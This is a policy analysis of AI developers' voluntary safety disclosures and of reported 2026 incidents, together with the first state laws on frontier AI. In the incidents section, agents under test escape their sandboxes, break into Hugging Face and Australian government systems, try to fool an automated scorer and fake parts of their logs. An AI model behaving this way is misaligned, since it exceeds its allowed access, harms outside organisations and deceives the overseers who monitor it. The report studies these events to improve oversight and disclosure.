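The documents vary widely in length. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, while Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, published about five weeks later, had more than 100. Six pages leave little room to explain any test, though a longer card is not necessarily more useful, since readers may struggle to find a test that went badly.

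Few AI developers publish enough for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined, 12 published results on their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and only IBM did the same for its risk evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model solved a question or reproduced an answer from its training data.

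AI developers publish results on some of the same benchmarks even though no rule requires it. Charnock and colleagues describe it as standard practice to report a new frontier model's scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. These scores are relevant to safety because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors, but high scores also attract customers. Developers have converged much less on measures of dangerous behaviour, where a high score is embarrassing instead of helping them sell.

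### Practices that spread and practices that lapsed

More AI developers have begun to publish reports on misuse, which describe how criminals or state agents tried to use a model and what the company did to stop them. OpenAI published one in February 2024 about hackers linked to foreign governments, and has issued more since. Google followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in March 2025, according to grading sheets that the Future of Life Institute compiled in late 2025. Google and Anthropic did not necessarily copy OpenAI, since Meta had long published similar reports about its social networks.

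Companies like this kind of report because it shows them catching someone else's wrongdoing. The same grading sheets record no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Voluntary disclosure seems to have spread fastest where companies had the least to lose from it, as the theory of disclosure costs would predict.

Promises to warn governments were less common. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims" to share information when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI at the time.

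Some other disclosures have become less common. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. About half of the companies that Wan and colleagues examined described the stages of their models' training, fewer than in earlier years.

The most serious retreat is in what safety frameworks promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This condition is defensible, because a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one. But it also means that companies with this condition can each wait for the others to pause first.

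The frameworks became longer and more detailed while one of their central commitments became weaker, which is a problem for measuring transparency by counting documents. To their credit, the companies disclosed the change, so readers can compare the old text with the new, but disclosure did not prevent the change.

### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. Two researchers score each item separately, then settle any disagreement. In 2025, they initially agreed on 89.4% of items. Companies see their draft scores and can respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average that year.

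| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The researchers changed their method both times, so the results do not by themselves show that openness improved and then collapsed. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 items each, so much of the rise came from asking. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions, making several of them stricter. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. The mix of companies also changed.

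The 17-point fall therefore doesn't compare like with like. Lower participation and individual cases, such as AI21 Labs withdrawing its energy figures, are better evidence of decline. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A standard questionnaire can elicit a lot of information without a legal requirement, but only while companies are willing to fill it in.

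The total score is also a poor measure of safety, because its 100 items cover matters such as water use, licensed data and the number of users, as well as a model's risks, the safeguards against them and monitoring after release. IBM scored 95 by answering nearly every question, which doesn't show that its model is the safest. The 13 companies averaged 32% on the items about risk and 40% on those about ability. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because results about ability help to sell a model, while results about risk may help someone to sue.

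Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, were in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all of them ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little benefit in a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may lead the worst performers to improve but give the leaders little reason to do so.

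### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they kept their commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%.

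Every company publicly reported what its model could do, but even OpenAI failed the items on reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had a way to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.

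A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and some had good reasons to keep security measures private. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

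The promises were also hard to score because of their wording. Two people scoring independently agreed on about 76% of the items, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vagueness. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy". The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them and require a progress report, perhaps after six months. Such a report could clarify whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its promises, which the scores alone cannot show.

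### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgment. Its July 2026 edition uses evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

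Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta was far behind at 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Information sharing counts for only one-sixth of the total grade. Anthropic received a B+ for it and a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks, so a developer can be fairly open about an approach that the reviewers consider inadequate. The information-sharing grade also covers matters unrelated to test results. One of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

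Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has a position in this debate. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. This objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework.

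The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It can therefore detect missing disclosures much better than exaggerated ones. It also sends companies a questionnaire. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) counted the participation of five leading companies as a gain for transparency. Five of nine companies answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had responded to earlier editions, did not.

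### The Hiroshima Process reports

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a system for developers to report how they follow the code. They all answer the same questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first synthesis, from September 2025, covered 20 organisations, a much wider group than the frontier developers.

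This is the voluntary scheme that looks most like a government form, because an official body wrote the questions. It makes companies' disclosures somewhat easier to compare. A reader can look up how two companies answered the same question about identifying risks, which is difficult with two system cards that have different headings.

Companies' answers to the Hiroshima Process questionnaire are mostly prose about their procedures. They may explain who reviews a model before release without giving the results of the review. The OECD does not grade the answers, and companies can complete the form with general descriptions. The Future of Life Institute tracks whether companies have filed a report, which shows that they were willing to take part but not whether they wrote anything useful. The Hiroshima Process has shown that competing companies in several countries will answer a common questionnaire,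 but it has not tested whether they would report comparable safety results.

### Models that work inside the company

Nearly all of these reports follow a model's release, but developers use their newest models before then to write code, run experiments and produce training data. A faulty or compromised model used this way could hide weaknesses in the company's software or corrupt the data used to train the next model. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad use within the company.

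Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, including models that customers can also use. A definition limited to unreleased models would let a developer stop reporting on a model's internal work once it released the model.

The proposal has four headings. "Capabilities" covers how an internal model compares with the public ones. "Usage" covers its tasks and how long it works without human direction. The other two are the safeguards around the model and the company's rules for its staff. Since answering everything could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think would reveal the most for the least trouble:

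- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- In which important areas are internal models ahead of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most promising for a standard form, because the answer is a number that readers could follow over time. The number would need a careful definition, since a company could truthfully report 100% if its experts glanced at every change for a few seconds. That is presumably why the question also covers the method of review.

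Developers could put the answers in a system card, but then internal work unrelated to that release would go unreported. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report at least every 90 days, and sooner if internal use changes significantly. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous report. The company would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

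AI companies already publish some information about how they test and use their models. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic has said that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos for bad behaviour before giving it to staff widely, and that staff reported becoming about four times as productive with it. These disclosures are informative, but they cannot be compared because each company chose what to disclose.

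New York and California both require confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries should include. A voluntary template could specify this and give officials something to compare before they write detailed instructions.

The hardest part is checking the answers, because almost nobody outside the company can examine an internal model, while customers and independent researchers can probe a public one. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could be used against them later. Their argument applies more to false statements than to vague ones. They leave the cost of reporting for others to study. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried a more direct check by giving the evaluation organisation METR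 access to their most capable internal models, for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies.

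## How did voluntary disclosure work in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems. Developers often had no clear legal duty to tell the public, so these incidents are the best evidence so far of how voluntary incident reporting works. The table covers six of them, with a dash where a date is missing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to those affected and to authorities | When the public knew | Who spoke first | Time from event to public |
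|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; authorities, — | Breach, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | Organisations, 27 July; authorities, — | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
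| OpenAI agents and a German website | May | — | — | September | Reuters | About 4 months |
| Meta system in an outside organisation's systems | — | — | — | August | Meta, apparently | — |
| Google, during a test | May | — | — | September | A press report | About 4 months |

The first three rows are based on detailed accounts. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. Much less is known about the other three. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, briefly mentions the Meta case and credits Reuters with linking OpenAI to the German website. Google confirmed its incident only after a press report.

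Developers were the first to disclose the incident in two of the six cases, affected parties in two, and reporters in two. Six cases are too few to treat these proportions as typical.

### When did the developers know?

OpenAI made its public disclosure one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, which would meet almost any deadline. But its August report describes earlier events from which a deadline could reasonably run. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation in which agents were doing similar things, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

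On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, told its vendor about the software flaw the next day and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The public learned of OpenAI's role 56 days after the May observation, 24 days after the June alert and 16 days after the 5 July discovery. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The events before the Hugging Face breach were also closer to near misses, and a company that reports only harm to outsiders would have had nothing to report until 20 July. If OpenAI had reported the near misses, someone outside the company might have questioned whether the tests should resume before the breach occurred.

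In Anthropic's case, more than 90% of the time between the earliest incidents and publication passed before the company knew about them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incidents dated to April. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Three days later it notified the organisations, except for one that it had still not reached when it told the public three days after that. Most of the delay also came before detection in the case of the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

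The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of this at some point in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the entry and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

### One company at two speeds

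OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role on the day it found the evidence, but took between 10 days and almost six weeks to tell Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information".

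That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI also had incomplete facts on 20 July. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was investigating it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. In Australia, by contrast, nobody was asking about the Medicare portal, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

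The contrast fits the theory that companies disclose sooner when outsiders know there is something to explain, but differences in severity could also explain it. Agents had taken over parts of Hugging Face's production systems, whereas the Medicare agent is not known to have reached any personal records. OpenAI was also handling many more cases by August, and having more people to notify may have slowed each notification.

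A notice can also fail because it is sent to the wrong place. OpenAI emailed a publicly available address, and Kwon later acknowledged that the company needed to use the right channels so that several parts of government would know. About two more weeks passed before the prime minister told the public. OpenAI could have published its own account in that time, but the government was also responsible for some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI had apologised publicly by 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

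### How the account of the Hugging Face breach grew

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explained how the intruder got in, what it reached and how the company responded. Hugging Face had also reported the breach to law enforcement. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it. It suggested that the model might be an unrestricted open model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. The public therefore had a good description of the break-in but did not know that it had begun as a safety test, a fact only OpenAI could supply.

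In its first summary on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and said it had reduced their safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability. The summary did not include when the intrusion started or when OpenAI discovered it. In it, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

Arnold and Llerena wrote that readers still needed to know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long detection took and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. They also asked how OpenAI would decide when to resume testing.

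OpenAI answered some of these questions over the next five weeks. In an update on 28 July, it disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. On 5 August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used the talk to build a chronology that began in early May, more than two months before the breach.

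The technical report of 26 August ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026). It gave the dates of the alerts, described how staff had responded and included a minute-by-minute timeline. In it, OpenAI explained how it had contained the agents and said that each type of work would need its own safeguards before the models involved could resume it. But OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but did not fully explain why they had not.

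Each new account made OpenAI's record look worse. In July the incident looked like a sudden escape through an unknown flaw, but by the end of August it looked like the last in a series of escapes that staff had partly noticed. This does not show that OpenAI hid anything in July, since it was still investigating and had labelled its first findings preliminary. But the information about the missed warnings, which was the most useful to other developers, came last, and nothing on the public record suggests that OpenAI had a clear duty to publish it.

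Anthropic's first account was more complete than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported how many test runs it had reviewed, when it found the incidents and notified the organisations, which models were involved, and which of them continued after signs that their targets were real. Its incidents were simpler to explain, because its models had gone through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic also had OpenAI's post from nine days earlier as an example.

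Anthropic also used the post to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's and to argue that its own were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the testing set-up was more to blame than the model's behaviour. That judgment may be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in it, and readers could not check it without the transcripts. The company promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. A company that chooses its own format can mix the facts with its defence, and readers then have to separate them.

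### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

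OpenAI said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues corrected that explanation, finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The correction matters to other developers because moving the answers somewhere safer would not remove the reason to attack a scorer.

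Repeated visits gave the investigators better evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and the investigators substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days originally planned, the published findings would have been less complete and less reliable.

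OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It put the period from 26 June to 13 July in scope, which excluded the events of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess several other subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI investigated the incident properly and planned adequate fixes
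- how the behaviour arose during training

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

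They also depended on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The transcripts themselves were also not fully reliable, because agents had faked small parts of at least 7% of them.

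The investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission to return faces the same conflict of interest, even if the company does not pay them.

As a result, the public has a detailed account of what the agents did but a much weaker one of how OpenAI managed them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's report partly answers that question, but the investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry would require running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and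 searching the training data.

### One disclosure led to others

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but affected parties often do not. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected its models in their systems. A reporting system that relied on victims to report breaches would have missed these two and perhaps the Medicare one.

Developers have the records needed to find such events, but they have to search them. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had made a public disclosure two days earlier. It examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its own records after the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's post of 16 July therefore led to a series of searches that uncovered events from April and June.

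This is strong evidence that incident reports benefit other companies and their potential victims. It also shows how much voluntary reporting depends on one company reporting first. Anthropic took only two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. Its records already contained the evidence, but the company had not searched them this way until July.

Such searches can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which used around 7,000 specialised processors to go through about 50 petabytes of data.

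### What candour brought the companies

Publication brought OpenAI more scrutiny. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the breach, and members of Congress demanded records, with little success. News coverage of the August report focused on its account of OpenAI's own mistakes, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A shorter report would have given journalists less material. Executives at other developers could reasonably conclude that they should describe their models' behavior without disclosing what their staff missed.

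But OpenAI would probably have faced scrutiny anyway, because the incident was serious and Hugging Face had already announced it. In Australia, officials complained mainly about the delay. The chair of the parliamentary inquiry called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and the prime minister said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to alert the government.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison. It disclosed its incidents before any outsider did, and its head of safeguards told the October hearing that the company had found no cases like OpenAI's in Australia. This does not prove that early disclosure protects a company, since Anthropic had no known Australian victim. At most, these cases suggest that a company draws scrutiny by disclosing an incident and may draw more if someone else discloses it first. Its decision then depends on how likely it thinks discovery is,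 and it may consider discovery very unlikely if the victim has not noticed the incident.

### The incidents missing from the table

The table can include only events that somebody made public. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no such failures. Google's incident had already happened in May, and Meta's became public within weeks.

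By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, but the public has heard details of only a few. Some notifications may concern the same incident, and many of the incidents may be minor. The number could grow, since OpenAI was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025.

Leaving out undisclosed incidents makes the count too low, and it probably also makes the average delay look shorter than it is. An incident from May that was still secret in early October had already gone undisclosed for more than four months, longer than most of the delays in the table, but the table cannot include it until someone reveals it.

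## What do the first AI disclosure laws require, and which events do they miss?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of one template. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

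The state laws made many voluntary publications mandatory. They did much less for incident disclosure, because their shared definition of a reportable event mostly requires someone to have already been hurt.

### Four sets of rules

The California entries in the table come from the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York entries rely mainly on National Law Review (2026), and the Illinois entries on law firm summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The last column gives the main terms of the AI Act and the Code's safety chapter.

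| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Closely similar thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each outside audit | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
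| Which incidents they report | Four categories of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
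| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt from public-records requests | Restricted access to internal-use summaries | Some incident reports exempt from public disclosure | Officials must protect confidential information |
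| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states require reports of imminent danger to go to the police or another suitable public safety authority, not only to the office that collects ordinary reports.

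Under California's law, a developer below the revenue threshold must publish little more than a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Both groups must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

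A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models in-house. The developer must follow its framework, so promises that were once voluntary become enforceable. It can still weaken them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, the companies that weakened their pledges to pause development could still have done so, but they would have had to explain the change.

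New York has gone further than California in finding out which companies its law covers. In November 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026). A new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the scheme. A research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' safety frameworks, which gives the state some of the expertise governments usually lack. Companies must renew their registration every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

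Illinois adds a requirement for annual audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. State officials can ask for the full report. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework might find weak monitoring that would not appear in any incident report, but the public may learn little about it from the summary.

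### What counts as a critical safety incident?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. The definition relies on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

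- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's act excludes some harms, however large. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

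The first category of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under this category to tell the state until the theft had killed or injured someone. By then, the developer might be unable to connect the harm to the stolen copy.

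The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Arnold and Llerena object that the authorities would hear about a disaster on this scale anyway. But the authorities could still learn from a report that an AI model was involved, which might not be obvious after a cyberattack or a disease outbreak.

The third category is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. California's act does not define "loss of control", but the injury requirement alone excludes most incidents in 2026. If an agent escaped from a test and deleted a company's customer records, the developer would not have to report it under this category, however expensive the damage was.

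The fourth category is the only one that does not require actual harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers should be able to test for deception without filing a report each time they find it. The other conditions are much harder to apply.

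### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the test?

OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No one is known to have been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's elements later that month and concluded that the breach arguably did not qualify.

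The first condition was that the agents had used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls. They bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had also tried to hide what they were doing.

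Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their logs and intended to fool the automated scorer. But the agents got out by exploiting a software flaw, so a lawyer could argue that the exploit subverted OpenAI's controls and the deception served another purpose. A broader reading would treat the faked logs themselves as an attempt to subvert monitoring.

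The next element concerns the evaluation. The breach took place during an evaluation meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to see whether the models would attack a real company. They think this element is arguably met, and it is probably the easiest of the three. A developer should not be able to avoid reporting an unexpected attack just because the model was being tested for something else at the time.

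The breach would also have had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do. But one could reasonably argue that the breach met this requirement. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as two of the three routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. Someone would have to judge how much a limited attack on one company indicates about the chance of a far larger one.

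An event must meet all three elements to fall in the category, so the category is narrower than any single element suggests. If a lawyer thought each element had an independent 70% chance of applying, the chance that all three applied would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A company that did not want to report would need a good argument against only one element.

The test also depends on whether a model was deceptive and whether its behaviour implies a greater danger. Establishing this often takes an investigation, which may not be finished when a report is due. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting rule is meant to produce this information, so the rule should not depend on having it already.

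California officials read the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so he did not have the best public evidence of deception. A spokesperson for the office also told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the statute fairly, but it does not explain why an attack by a developer's own escaped agents should not be reportable.

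According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the other intrusions that Anthropic, Meta and Reuters had revealed by early September. The shorter 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference, because they start only once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. An event that does not meet the definition of such an incident does not trigger the deadline.

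GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The Code of Practice fits this event better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if no one is injured. It requires an initial report within five days. But the notification does not by itself prove that European law required it. OpenAI may have reported out of caution, and the Act's own definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm.

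The European rules have a different weakness. GovAI notes that they do not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. If OpenAI's notice contained a useful warning about test environments, Anthropic and Google may not have received it.

### How the definition became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more events. The table compares the July 2025 definition, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the one that became law that September.

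| Category | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm must occur; threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Harm must occur; threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury only |
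| Deception of the developer | No need to show greater catastrophic risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

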